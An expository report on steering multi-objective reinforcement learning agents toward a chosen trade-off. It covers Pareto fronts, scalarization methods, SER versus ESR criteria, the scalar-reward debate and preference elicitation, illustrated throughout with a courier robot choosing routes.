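# Steering reinforcement learning agents that have several objectives toward a chosen trade-off

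## Agents with several objectives and what it means to steer them

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of it. In the standard version the reward is a single number, but many real tasks have several objectives that conflict. A car that drives more aggressively gives its passengers a rougher ride, and a chatbot that answers every request will eventually give a dangerous answer. Multi-objective reinforcement learning studies agents with several rewards. Steering such an agent means getting it to make the trade-off between them that its designer or user wants.

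### From one reward to a list of rewards

In *Thinking in Trade-Offs*, Röpke (2026) introduces the basic vocabulary with the example of a traffic signal. The signal is the *agent*, and the road network around it is the *environment*. At any moment the environment is in some *state* (how long the queues are, whether a pedestrian is waiting), and the agent picks an *action*, such as extending the green phase. The agent's rule for picking actions is its *policy*, which is now usually a neural network. Each action brings a *reward*, and the total reward over a whole run, or *episode*, is the *return*.

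Later rewards often count for less. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the reward once more with every step that passes, so that

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step adds 8.1 to the return. Most environments involve chance, so the same policy can produce different returns on different runs. Training therefore aims for the highest *expected* return, meaning the average over many runs. The states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to the next, rewards and discount factor together make up a Markov decision process, or MDP.

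Röpke's traffic signal has more than one thing to care about, though. A longer green phase in one direction delays everybody else, long queues raise emissions, and frequent switching may compromise safety. The usual model for this is the multi-objective Markov decision process. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, define it by a single change to the MDP: the reward becomes a list of numbers, one for each *objective*. The return then becomes a list as well, and so does the expected return, which goes by the name of the policy's *value vector*:

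V(π) = E[**r**₁ + γ**r**₂ + γ²**r**₃ + …]

Here π is the policy, E is the average over many runs, and each bold **r** is a list. Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on the fact that one of any two different numbers is always larger, but with two different lists there may be no larger one.

### Three routes for a courier robot

Suppose a courier robot picks one of three routes at the start of each shift. The route determines the robot's two rewards, one for deliveries and one for the safety margin it keeps from people and traffic.

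| Route | Deliveries | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 1 |
| Middle | 6 | 4 |
| Careful | 1 | 10 |

"Always take fast" is a policy with value vector (10, 1). One policy *Pareto-dominates* another when it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. Fast scores higher than middle on deliveries (10 against 6) but lower on safety (1 against 4). Fast and middle both score higher than careful on deliveries but lower on safety. So no route dominates any other.

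A fourth route worth (5, 3) would be worse than middle on both objectives, so nobody who values deliveries and safety would have a reason to choose it. The *Pareto front* is the set of value vectors that remain after removing every policy like this one. No outcome on the front can be improved on one objective without giving something up on another. For the courier, the front consists of fast, middle and careful.

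Choosing the best member of the front requires further information about how much a delivery matters relative to a point of safety, and people have to provide that information.

### Choosing a route at random

The operator can also toss a coin each morning to choose between the fast and careful routes. If the robot takes each route on half its shifts, it averages (5.5, 5.5), a balance that none of the three routes gives on its own.

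In general, a robot that takes fast with probability p and careful otherwise averages (1 + 9p, 10 − 9p). These points lie on a straight line between the two routes, and their two numbers always add up to 11. Middle's add up to 10, which is bad news for middle. With p = 5/9 the average is (6, 5): as many deliveries as middle and a better safety margin. Every p from 5/9 to 2/3 dominates middle in the same way. So once the operator permits coin-tossing, middle drops off the front, and the front becomes the whole line from fast to careful. (For the same geometric reason, no weighted sum of the two scores ever ranks middle first.)

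The coin-tossing robot's safety margin averages 5.5, but on any given day it is either 10 or 1, and a pedestrian who meets the robot on a fast day gets no benefit from the careful days. Replacing the coin with a fixed schedule, such as fast on Mondays and careful on Tuesdays, makes the robot predictable but leaves the margin at 1 on fast days.

*A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dam. A policy with some chance of opening the gates and draining the reservoir onto the town below is unacceptable, however good its other outcomes are. *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) contrasts a commuter, who cares about average travel time over months of trips, with a patient, who may get only one chance to choose a treatment and so cares how good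 or bad each single outcome would be. Whether middle belongs on the courier's front therefore depends on which policies people decide to allow, and Hayes and colleagues want them to decide this before anyone selects an algorithm.

### Conflicts in robots, cars and language models

In *PCHC*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they trained a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, to get up from the floor. Withstanding pushes takes more joint torque, which uses more energy. Their policy receives two weights as input, one for energy and one for robustness, and they tested it at five settings in 1,000 parallel simulations each. With all the weight on energy, the robot used 463 joules on average and stayed upright under strong pushes in 62% of trials. With all the weight on robustness, it used 666 joules and stayed upright in 97%. Equal weights gave 518 joules and 76%. The comparison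 policy, built on an earlier method called HoST that offers only one fixed compromise, used 550 joules and stayed upright in 69%, so the equal-weights setting dominates it on these two measures.

*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025) describes a second conflict for humanoid robots, between walking at the speed the operator commands and giving way when a person pushes the robot.

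Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, trained a driving agent in the CARLA traffic simulator with four style objectives: aggressiveness, comfort, speed and efficiency. On one right turn, sideways acceleration peaked at 0.9 m/s² with full weight on comfort and at 4.2 m/s² with full weight on aggressiveness. A separate reward for basic competence penalizes collisions and leaving the road, and the user's weights do not affect it. This division is sensible because no choice of style can switch off the collision penalty. The penalty does not prevent every collision, though, and even the best version of the agent sometimes hit things. That version completed 57% of its routes on average.

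In language models, the standard pair of objectives is helpfulness and harmlessness. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, use training data that compares the same two answers separately on each objective. These comparisons conflict when one answer is more helpful and the other is more harmless. Some earlier methods keep only the pairs without such conflicts, but Vu and colleagues found that removing every conflicting pair can discard useful information and make the trained model worse.

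The conflict can also damage the reward signal. Developers usually train a chatbot against a *reward model*, a network that learns from human judgements to score answers. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models, some on helpfulness data, some on harmlessness data and some on both. Of the test cases that at least one single-objective model judged correctly, the mixed models also got about 57% right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. This measure is strict because it compares a mixed model with the better of two models on every case and counts their lucky guesses as correct. The models were also small (GPT-2 and SmolLM2). Even so, the mixed models did worse than the single-objective models on many individual tasks, which suggests that combining two objectives into one score loses information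 before the chatbot's own training begins.

### What steering requires

"Steering" also has a narrower technical meaning. *The Steering Approach for Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Mannor and Shimkin, 2001) used it for bringing an agent's long-run average reward vector into a target set, and *An Online Multiobjective Policy Gradient for Long-run Average-reward Markov Decision Process* (2025) continues that work. The newer paper's method measures the gap between the average reward so far and the nearest point in the target set, then weights the rewards in the direction of that gap.

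Suppose the courier's target is an average of at least 5 on both objectives. After one fast shift, the average is (10, 1). The nearest point in the target is (10, 5), so the average falls short only on safety. Safety therefore gets all the weight, and the robot chooses a careful shift. This brings the average to (5.5, 5.5), inside the target. Another fast shift would move it to (7, 4), and the correction would repeat.

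In the broader sense, steering can fail at three places, and the courier is simple enough to show each.

Someone has to state the wanted trade-off precisely, because an instruction such as "be quick but careful" does not determine which route to take. This report calls that statement the *setting*, though the field uses various names for it. It can be a set of weights, a threshold such as "safety at least 4", a priority order, a target return, or a utility function (a formula that gives each list of values one score). Hayes and colleagues object to the common practice of leaving this choice to whoever writes the reward code. An engineer who assigns one number to a flood and another to a kilowatt-hour has made a decision that belongs to the government or the people who live by the lake.

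The setting must also be one that some policy can achieve. No amount of training will get the courier to (8, 8), because no route or mixture of routes has scores that add up to more than 11. Rodriguez-Soto also notes that some utility functions have no optimal policy, even when they are clearly specified and the problem has finitely many states and actions. Suppose the operator permits mixing and wants as many deliveries as possible while average safety stays *strictly above* 5. Taking fast on slightly fewer than 5/9 of shifts meets this condition, but a share slightly closer to 5/9 always meets it too and delivers more, so there is no best share. Changing the requirement to "at least 5" fixes this.

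Finally, the training method has to find the right policy, and in practice this step falls short most often. Equal changes in the weights do not produce equal changes in behaviour. As Li and colleagues moved weight from energy to robustness in four equal steps, the humanoid's success rate rose by 6, 8, 16 and 5 percentage points. An engineer who tunes a single reward by hand cannot see this pattern. Hayes and colleagues call the process "semi-blind" because the engineer stops at the first acceptable behaviour and never learns what else was available. They cite two studies of a wet clutch, a part that should engage both quickly and smoothly. The first got acceptable results with one hand-built reward, and the second found better policies by trying several utility functions.

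An agent that accepts a setting as an input can fail by ignoring it. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) warn that such an agent can still do well on the field's standard measures. They define *controllability* as the degree to which changing the setting produces the intended change in behaviour.

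### Before training or after

Some researchers doubt that several objectives need special treatment. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that everything we mean by goals can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. If so, one could choose the trade-off first, merge the rewards and train as usual. Roijers and colleagues wrote their 2013 survey partly in reply, when the literature was growing but fragmented and researchers rarely explained why a problem needed several rewards. Their argument concerns when people know which trade-off they want, and they do not deny that merging is often possible in principle.

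In one example, a public transport system trades travel time against pollution, and the price of pollution credits changes daily. Replanning the whole system every day is infeasible, so planners can instead compute a set of policies once and choose among them each day based on the price. In another example, a new train line would spoil a beautiful view. People find it hard to assign a weight to beauty in the abstract, but much easier to choose between specific plans. A single policy is enough only when the weights are known in advance, and even then a complicated utility function can make the combined single-objective problem very hard to solve.

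The 2022 practical guide by Hayes and colleagues added cases in which the agent learns the user's wishes during training or those wishes change later. It also turned the survey's taxonomy into a workflow that starts from the user. Since then, researchers have moved from applying the methods to small benchmark problems to using them on humanoids and language models.

The main difference for the person in charge is whether they can still change the setting after training. A setting fixed before training gives them one behaviour to test and approve, but changing it means training again. An adjustable setting avoids retraining but gives them a whole range of behaviours to check. Li and colleagues also trained their humanoid to walk, with stride length and stability as the two objectives. In simulation, they switched it mid-task from full weight on stride length to full weight on stability, and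 it changed its gait without becoming unstable.

That distinction divides the main families of methods. Weighting multiplies each reward by a fixed number and trains on the sum. Reward shaping adds extra rewards that guide the agent while it learns, ideally without changing which policy is best. Constrained training maximises one objective while holding the others to a threshold. Multi-policy methods learn a set of policies along the Pareto front and let someone choose among them afterwards. Preference-conditioned training produces a single policy that takes the setting as an input, as the humanoid's and the simulated car's policies do.

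## Stating the trade-off: weights, thresholds, priorities or a utility function

An operator can translate the instruction "be quick but careful" into several settings, which lead the courier robot to choose different routes. In the table, d is a route's deliveries and s is its safety margin. The last column applies if the operator lets the robot vary its route from shift to shift and judges it by its averages.

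| Setting | Rule | Best single route | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | maximise 0.5d + 0.5s | fast or careful (tie) | any mixture of fast and careful |
| Threshold | maximise d, with s at least 4 | middle | fast on 2/3 of shifts, careful on the rest: (7, 4) |
| Strict priority | maximise s, use d only to break ties | careful | careful every time |
| Priority with slack | keep everything within 6 of the best s, then maximise d | middle | fast on 2/3 of shifts, careful on the rest: (7, 4) |
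| Chebyshev | minimise the larger of 10 − d and 10 − s | middle | fast and careful equally: (5.5, 5.5) |

### Weights

The formula for a weighted sum is:

u(**v**) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, give the example of a car passenger who wants to save money, is in no hurry and has a bad back. The weights are 0.1 for speed, 0.5 for cost saving and 0.4 for comfort. At a speed bump, braking gives rewards of (−0.4, 0.4, 2.1), for a weighted sum of 1. Accelerating gives (5, −0.2, −1), for a weighted sum of 0, so the car should brake.

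Weights work as exchange rates. For this passenger, one point of comfort is worth four points of speed, whatever the car is doing and however much comfort it already offers. This fixed rate makes a weighted sum easy to write down, but it also rules out some reasonable choices. If the courier's deliveries have weight w and its safety has weight 1 − w, fast scores 1 + 9w, middle 4 + 2w and careful 10 − 9w. Middle beats fast only if w is below 3/7 and beats careful only if w is above 6/11, so it never scores highest. As an operator raises w from 0 to 1, the robot switches from careful to fast at 0.5 and doesn't otherwise change.

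### Thresholds and priorities

A threshold is easier to discuss because it is in the objective's own units. People who cannot say how many deliveries a point of safety is worth may still know that the margin has to reach 4. The rule is to maximise v₁ subject to v₂ ≥ c. With c = 4, fast fails, and the rule selects middle because it delivers more than careful. With c = 4.1, only careful passes, and deliveries fall from 6 to 1. The operator cannot foresee that drop from the threshold alone, so it helps to try several before settling on one.

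A strict priority order, or *lexicographic* order, works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. If safety comes first, the courier takes the careful route, and deliveries matter only when choosing between routes with exactly the same margin. Exact ties are rare among measured averages, so in practice the lower objectives have almost no influence.

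Allowing some slack on higher-priority objectives gives the lower ones more influence. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines this as a series of filters. The first keeps every policy whose expected return on the top objective is within ε₁ of the best. The second keeps those remaining policies that are within ε₂ of the best among them on the next objective, and so on down the list. With a slack of 6 on safety, the careful and middle policies pass the first filter, and the middle policy is chosen because it makes more deliveries. With a slack of 5, only the careful policy passes.

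Another variant combines the priority order with a threshold by counting the top objective only up to a limit. If the robot's safety counts as min(s, 4), the middle and careful routes tie at 4, and the middle route wins because it makes more deliveries. This variant differs from a plain threshold when no route reaches the threshold. No route has a safety margin of 11, so "maximise deliveries with safety at least 11" has no solution, but the priority version with a limit of 11 still picks the safest route.

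Priority orders are an old idea in this field, but agents have difficulty learning to follow them. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) credits Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári with proposing multi-criteria reinforcement learning in 1998 and working out initial conditions under which classical results carry over to it. One of these results is the Bellman equation, which most learning algorithms use to compute the value of a situation from the values of the situations that can follow it. But with a limit on the *total* safety score, the best next move can depend on how much safety the robot has already collected, which the ordinary equation doesn't account for. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) notes that the few earlier methods for such tasks were heuristics without guarantees for this reason,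 and that some of them could fail to reach the goal.

Where the slack applies also matters. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) applies it to every decision. The algorithm finds the best action for the top objective, keeps all actions within ε of it, and uses the next objective to choose among them. Small losses on the top objective can then add up. A hundred decisions that each give up 0.1 may lose 10 over the whole run, so a slack that looks negligible per step may allow a larger total loss than the operator intended.

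Priorities with limits are used in practice. In radiotherapy planning, *Trading robustness* (2025) describes a procedure that improves each objective up to a prescribed clinical goal while constraining the others. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) ranks the reward functions for a language model. The method finds the highest-ranked objective on which an answer falls short and corrects the model toward a specialist model for that objective. It then adjusts any correction that opposes a higher-ranked specialist, because a gain on a lower-ranked objective is not supposed to make up for a loss on a higher-ranked one.

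### Chebyshev scalarization

Chebyshev scalarization (also spelled Tchebycheff) starts from an ideal point **z**, often the best achievable value of each objective taken separately. It then picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall from that point is smallest:

minimise maxᵢ wᵢ(zᵢ − vᵢ)

The courier's ideal point is (10, 10). The fast route falls short of it by 0 and 9, the middle route by 4 and 6, and the careful route by 9 and 0. With equal weights, the largest shortfalls are 9, 6 and 9, so the middle route wins. No weighted sum can select this route, but here it wins for any delivery weight between 0.4 and about 0.69, so the operator doesn't have to set the weight precisely.

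There is a price for looking only at the worst shortfall. An improved middle route worth (8, 4) would still have a largest shortfall of 6, so the rule sees no difference between it and the old one. A smooth version avoids this by letting every shortfall count a little:

minimise μ log Σᵢ exp(wᵢ(zᵢ − vᵢ)/μ)

*Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the smoothed rule approaches the original rule as μ shrinks to zero and a weighted sum as μ grows. With weights of 0.5 each, the courier takes the middle route at μ = 1, but at μ = 20 the fast and careful routes rank above it again. An engineer who treats μ as a technical detail can therefore change the trade-off by accident.

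Changing the ideal point can also change the robot's choice. If someone overestimated the best possible safety margin at 20, the largest shortfalls would be 19, 16 and 10, and the robot would switch to careful with the same weights. In reinforcement learning, nobody knows the ideal point in advance. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies that take the trade-off as an input, uses an estimate that changes during training. In its tests on fronts with deep dents, like the one where middle sits, the smooth Chebyshev rule gave the most robust results, while weighted sums did poorly.

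Settings can also be combined. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first restricts the choice to policies that satisfy safety constraints, then applies a smooth Chebyshev rule to choose among them. According to the paper, the rule covers the whole Pareto front and lets users control the trade-off through the weights. However, these properties hold for the exact optimum at each setting, which a trained network may not reach.

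### When to apply a utility function

Weighted sums and Chebyshev scores are both utility functions, and the operator is free to write others. Suppose a shift is only as good as its weaker score, so that u(d, s) = min(d, s). Before anyone can optimise this, the operator has to decide when to apply it. One option is to average the returns over many episodes and score the average. The other is to score each episode and average the scores. With **G** for the list of returns from one episode, the two criteria are:

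- scalarised expected returns (SER): u(E[**G**])
- expected scalarised returns (ESR): E[u(**G**)]

| Courier's policy | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 1 | 1 |
| Always middle | 4 | 4 |
| Always careful | 1 | 1 |
| Fast or careful, equally often | 5.5 | 1 |

The coin-tossing robot averages (5.5, 5.5), so its score under SER is 5.5, the best in the table. But each of its shifts has one score of 1, so its score under ESR is 1, and middle scores highest. For a weighted sum, SER and ESR give the same result, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. This is one reason people who only use weights can overlook the choice between them.

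SER suits Rodriguez-Soto's daily commuter, and ESR suits the patient with a single treatment to choose. But the choice depends on whether a good day makes up for a bad one, not only on whether the decision is repeated. Hayes and colleagues point out that someone who makes the same journey every day might still want each trip to be balanced. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning & Planning for the Expected Scalarised Returns* (Hayes, 2022) illustrates this with a fossil-fuel power station. SER is right if the station has an annual limit on carbon dioxide, because clean days compensate for dirty ones, but the station needs ESR if the limit is daily.

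The choice also affects what kind of policy the agent needs. Deschamps and colleagues describe a delivery truck with two clients, A and B, and a utility equal to the number of deliveries received by whichever client gets fewer. Serving only A on some days and only B on others looks fair on average, but each day one client gets nothing and may end the contract. To do well under ESR, the truck must track whom it has served that day and choose the next delivery accordingly.

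Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, add a third possibility: applying the utility function at every step. Many gentle bumps in a car do not cause the injuries of one hard crash, so it makes sense to score each impact before adding up the scores. They argue that one problem may need all three criteria at once. In their example, three workers handle toxic substances, and each dose depends on the worker's skill and the task. The most skilled worker receives about 17.5 units a day from the worst task, below the level of 25 around which their model of immediate harm rises most steeply. But 30 such days add up to 525, well past the corresponding monthly level of 400. Rotating the task spreads the monthly dose, but the next most skilled worker would receive 28 units in a single day. A schedule based on one timescale can therefore be harmful on another, and Mertens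 and colleagues know of no method that optimises for all of them together.

### Utility functions without a best policy, and preferences without a utility function

A precise setting can still be impossible to optimise, as with the courier that had to keep its average safety strictly above 5. Rodriguez-Soto proves that this can happen even when more of any objective always raises the utility. The counterexample has one decision between two actions, worth (1, 0) and (0, 1). The utility of an average (x, y) is

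u(x, y) = x/2 + y, plus a bonus of 1 if x is greater than 0

An agent that takes the first action with probability p averages (p, 1 − p). For any p above zero, its utility is 2 − p/2, so a smaller p is always better. But at p = 0 the bonus disappears and the utility drops to 1. The utility can get arbitrarily close to 2 but never reach it, so no value of p is optimal. The designer presumably wanted the agent not to neglect x completely, and a minimum such as x ≥ 0.05 would ensure that while giving the problem an optimum.

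The sudden jump in the bonus causes the trouble. Under SER, Rodriguez-Soto shows that a *continuous* utility function, one without jumps, has a best policy from any starting state if the problem has finitely many states and actions. The value vectors that policies can reach form a bounded set that includes its edge, and a continuous function reaches a maximum on such a set. Weighted sums and Chebyshev scores are both continuous, so the result covers them.

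Guaranteeing one policy that is best from *every* state requires stronger conditions. Under SER, it is sufficient for the utility to be a weighted sum, possibly with a constant added, or a strictly increasing function of such a sum. Chebyshev scores do not meet this condition, and Rodriguez-Soto gives a case where they fail. The agent receives (1, 0) in the first step, then chooses between (2, 20) and (3, 1). The ideal point is (3.5, 20) and the weights are 1 and 1/19. At the start, the agent compares the totals (3, 20) and (4, 1), whose largest weighted gaps from the ideal point are 0.5 and 1, so it prefers the first. At the second step, it compares only the remaining rewards, (2, 20) and (3, 1), whose largest gaps are 1.5 and 1, so it prefers the second. An agent that reconsiders at that point would abandon its plan because it leaves out the (1, 0) already received. An agent that keeps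 a running total can avoid this.

The guarantees are weaker under ESR, though they still hold for weighted sums. For continuous functions, the proof relies on an assumption that Rodriguez-Soto leaves unproved. It assumes that any return some policy can produce can also be produced by a *stationary* policy, one that depends only on the current state. Even with that assumption, the conclusion that some stationary policy is optimal among all policies seems too strong. For example, suppose a truck has a single state, a discount factor of 0.9 and a choice at every step between rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each run then yields a total of 10, split between two clients. A suitable fixed sequence of choices splits it 5–5 every time, for a utility of 5 if utility is the smaller share. A stationary policy either ignores one client or picks at random, in which case the split varies from run to run and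 the smaller share averages less than 5.

Strict priority is the standard example of a preference that cannot be written as a utility function. With only three routes, 100s + d ranks careful first, middle second and fast last, as a safety-first rule does. But the two can disagree when policies mix routes. Compare (7, 4), a mixture of fast and careful, with a policy that takes middle on 999 shifts out of 1,000 and careful on the other, which averages (5.995, 4.006). A safety-first rule ranks the second policy higher, but 100s + d gives it about 406.6, less than the first policy's 407. With a weight larger than 100, the same error still occurs when the difference in s is small enough.

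The general argument, which goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu, rules out every formula. At each safety level between 1 and 10, mixtures of the three routes offer a range of deliveries. A utility function would have to give each level its own interval of scores, and no two intervals could overlap. Each interval would then contain a fraction that no other interval contains. But there are more safety levels than fractions, so no such utility function exists.

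That matters less in practice than it sounds, because the operator usually needs only the best policy, not a full ranking. Rodriguez-Soto proves that a utility function with the same best policies exists whenever the preference can compare any two options, contains no cycles and has a best policy in each state. Strict priority meets these conditions, and 100s + d ranks careful first even when mixtures are allowed. The proof gives little help in finding such a function, because it assigns high scores to the best policies and zero to the rest, which requires already knowing which policies are best. A function found for one set of routes may also fail for another. If a route worth (12, 9.99) were added, 100s + d would rank it first, while a strict safety-first rule would still rank careful first.

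### The dispute over a single reward

These results bear on a debate about whether a single reward is enough. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed in *Reward is Enough* (2021) that maximising a scalar reward, meaning a single number, is sufficient to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. They wrote that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as attitudes to risk, and they treated multi-objective learning as a special case that a general solution would cover. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues disagreed on nearly every point in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021).

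Their mathematical objection is that weighted sums miss some trade-offs, and the courier's middle route is one of them. But a single reward does not have to be a weighted sum. If the robot receives min(d, s) as its reward at the end of each shift, it gets 1 for the fast route, 4 for the middle route and 1 for the careful route, so it can learn the middle route from a single reward.

One number fails when the operator judges by averages. Under SER with the same utility, tossing a coin between fast and careful scores 5.5, and either route alone scores 1. A robot with one reward per shift gets from the coin toss exactly the average of what it gets from the two routes, and an average cannot be higher than both. So no reward per shift, however cleverly designed, makes the coin toss better than fast and also better than careful. (Treating a whole month as one long episode, with a reward at the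 end, would get around this, but learning from one reward a month is slow.)

Bowling and colleagues turned this kind of observation into a theorem. They describe a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, the sequences of everything the agent observes and does. They prove that a scalar reward based only on the latest experience can express the goal if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. Two are modest, requiring that the preference rank any two options and contain no cycles. The other three exclude several of the settings described above.

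*Independence* means that mixing two options with the same third option must not reverse their order. Suppose the courier's first priority is an average safety of at least 4, and its second is to deliver as much as possible. Middle is then better than fast, which fails the threshold. If each is mixed half and half with careful, middle becomes (3.5, 7) and fast becomes (5.5, 5.5). The order reverses, because both mixtures meet the threshold and fast's delivers more.

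*Continuity* requires that if careful is better than middle and middle is better than fast, some mixture of careful and fast is exactly as good as middle. A strict safety-first rule violates this. Under that rule, the mixture beats middle when fast is used on less than 2/3 of shifts and loses when it is used on more. At exactly 2/3, the mixture gives (7, 4), which still beats middle because it ties on safety and delivers more.

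The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, roughly requires that an experience not change which future is better, though it may add a fixed amount to the value of what follows and scale that value down. The delivery truck violates this because after a delivery to either client, A or B, the other becomes the better one to serve next. This violation is the easiest to repair. Bowling and colleagues discuss a similar case, a goal that penalises variation in the return, and solve it by letting the reward depend on a record of past events.

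Their theorem neither confirms nor refutes the reward hypothesis, because people can disagree about whether a goal that breaks an axiom is sensible. An annual emissions limit has the same structure as an operator's average threshold, and regulators have good reasons for setting one. It is therefore hard to accept that such an operator is simply confused, even though the axioms come from the theory of rational choice. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the hypothesis must also give up goals whose values cannot be compared or measured on a common scale. A reward that depends only on the latest experience may be unable to express even simple tasks. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate an earlier theorem that every finite environment has some division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable that no such reward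 can express. Bowling and colleagues discuss the example "take a different action in each of these two states", with no preference about which action goes where.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that vector rewards are the more general case, because a scalar is a vector with one entry. This is correct, but it does not show that intelligence needs the extra entries. Their comparison with biology is also inconclusive, because evolution produced animals' separate drives for food, water and company by selecting for reproductive success alone. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent with one reward might develop several internal ones in the same way, but reply that building them in is more practical.

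On safety, Vamplew and colleagues compare Silver and colleagues' example of an agent rewarded for each round pebble with the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips. The danger there comes from omitting things that people care about. Designers can make that mistake with several rewards as well as with one, and a scalar reward can include a penalty for harm. Vamplew and colleagues concede that having several objectives would not guarantee control over a superhuman system.

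Their practical case is stronger. An agent that receives only the total reward cannot separate the part that came from deliveries from the part that came from safety, so it has no basis for adapting when the operator changes the weights. Accident investigators have the same problem. Hayes and colleagues imagine a household robot that has destroyed a vase. If it learned from one combined reward, it can report only that swerving would have lowered its expected score by 3.451. With separate objectives, it could report that swerving would have spared the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by half a percentage point. The owner could then check whether that estimate was wrong or whether the robot had put too much weight on a small risk to the dog.

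## Finding out which trade-off people want

Few people can say offhand that deliveries should count for 0.4 and safety for 0.6. The right numbers also depend on the units. If the robot's log counted parcels instead, with ten parcels to a delivery, each parcel would need a tenth of a delivery's weight, relative to safety, to express the same preference. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, add that numerical ratings drift with people's mood, which may depend on something as trivial as the weather. Most people find it easier to say which of two films they prefer than to score each one, and their comparisons are more consistent over time.

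### Demonstrating or picking a policy

Besides comparing two outcomes, people can demonstrate the behaviour they want or pick a policy from a displayed set.

If an operator drives the careful route by hand, and we assume a weighted sum, the deliveries weight is at most 0.5, because otherwise the fast route would score higher. One demonstration is therefore evidence that the operator prefers the chosen route to every alternative, provided they managed to do what they wanted. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee who keeps the mug away from a laptop but pays little attention to a bystander. A robot that takes the demonstration at face value misjudges how much the bystander matters. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues,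 2026) points out that rewards learned from demonstrations may also separate the best behaviour from the rest without ranking the rest correctly.

Demonstrations are also physically tiring. In a study by Merker and colleagues, people who guided a robot arm by hand rated the physical demand at 31.7 on average on a standard workload questionnaire, while people who answered comparison questions rated it at 3.8. The researchers found no significant difference in overall workload, but with only 12 people in each group, they could have missed one.

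Picking from a displayed set takes less effort, but someone has to compute the set first. *Learning a Policy from User Preferences* (Zeng, 2025) has the user choose during training instead. After each round the user picks the best policy so far, and the search continues only from policies that score at least z − δ√|z| on every objective, where z is the chosen policy's score on that objective and δ controls how far below z a policy may fall. If the operator picks the middle policy and δ is 1, the minimums are about 3.6 deliveries and 2 points of safety, which rules out both the fast and careful policies. The user can still return to an older policy that falls below the minimums.

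Zeng tested this only on simulated users who scored policies by fixed weighted sums. The search found the policy they preferred sooner when they cared mostly about one objective, but it could get stuck near a mediocre policy. The simulated users also could not change their minds as they learned what was possible, as real users may.

### Answers that no weights can explain

Suppose an operator says that middle is better than fast. Under a weighted sum, that requires a deliveries weight w below 3/7 (about 0.43). If the operator then says that middle is also better than careful, w must be above 6/11 (about 0.55), so no weight fits both answers.

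The operator's answers are reasonable. Anyone who wants a safety margin of at least 4, and then as many deliveries as possible, would give exactly these answers. So would anyone who judges a shift by its weaker score. The mistake is assuming a weighted sum, and asking more questions about weights won't fix it. This operator's preferences should instead be modelled with a threshold, a Chebyshev rule or some other utility function.

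Software that assumes weights may never notice, because it has to allow for mistakes. The usual way to do so is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If u(A) and u(B) are the scores of two options, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B)))

The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores. With equal weights, fast scores 5.5 and middle 5, so the model predicts that a user picks fast 62% of the time. A gap of 3 points would raise this to 95%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed answers most probable.

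If the weights sum to one, w ≈ 0.56 best fits the operator's two answers. At that weight fast scores highest, so the robot would take a route that the operator has just rejected. The fitted model gives the operator's preference for middle over fast a probability of less than 30%, in effect treating it as a slip. Asking the same question a few more times would reveal the problem, because the operator would keep giving the same answer, which would be unlikely if it were a slip.

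### Learning several rewards from comparisons

Sometimes the objectives themselves have no reward functions yet. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, learn them from comparisons, using a reward model with one output per objective. A "teacher" sees two short clips of behaviour along with a set of weights, and says which clip is better under those weights or that neither is. The Bradley-Terry score of a clip is the weighted sum of the model's outputs, added up over the clip with later steps discounted. Training then goes round a loop:

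1. The agent acts under various weights, and the program stores its experience with the reward model's current scores.
2. At regular intervals the program draws 300 pairs of clips and 10 sets of weights, and the teacher judges every pair under every set.
3. The program adjusts the reward model to make the teacher's answers more probable.
4. It rescores all the stored experience with the new model.
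5. It trains a single policy that takes the weights as an input, using an existing algorithm called envelope Q-learning.

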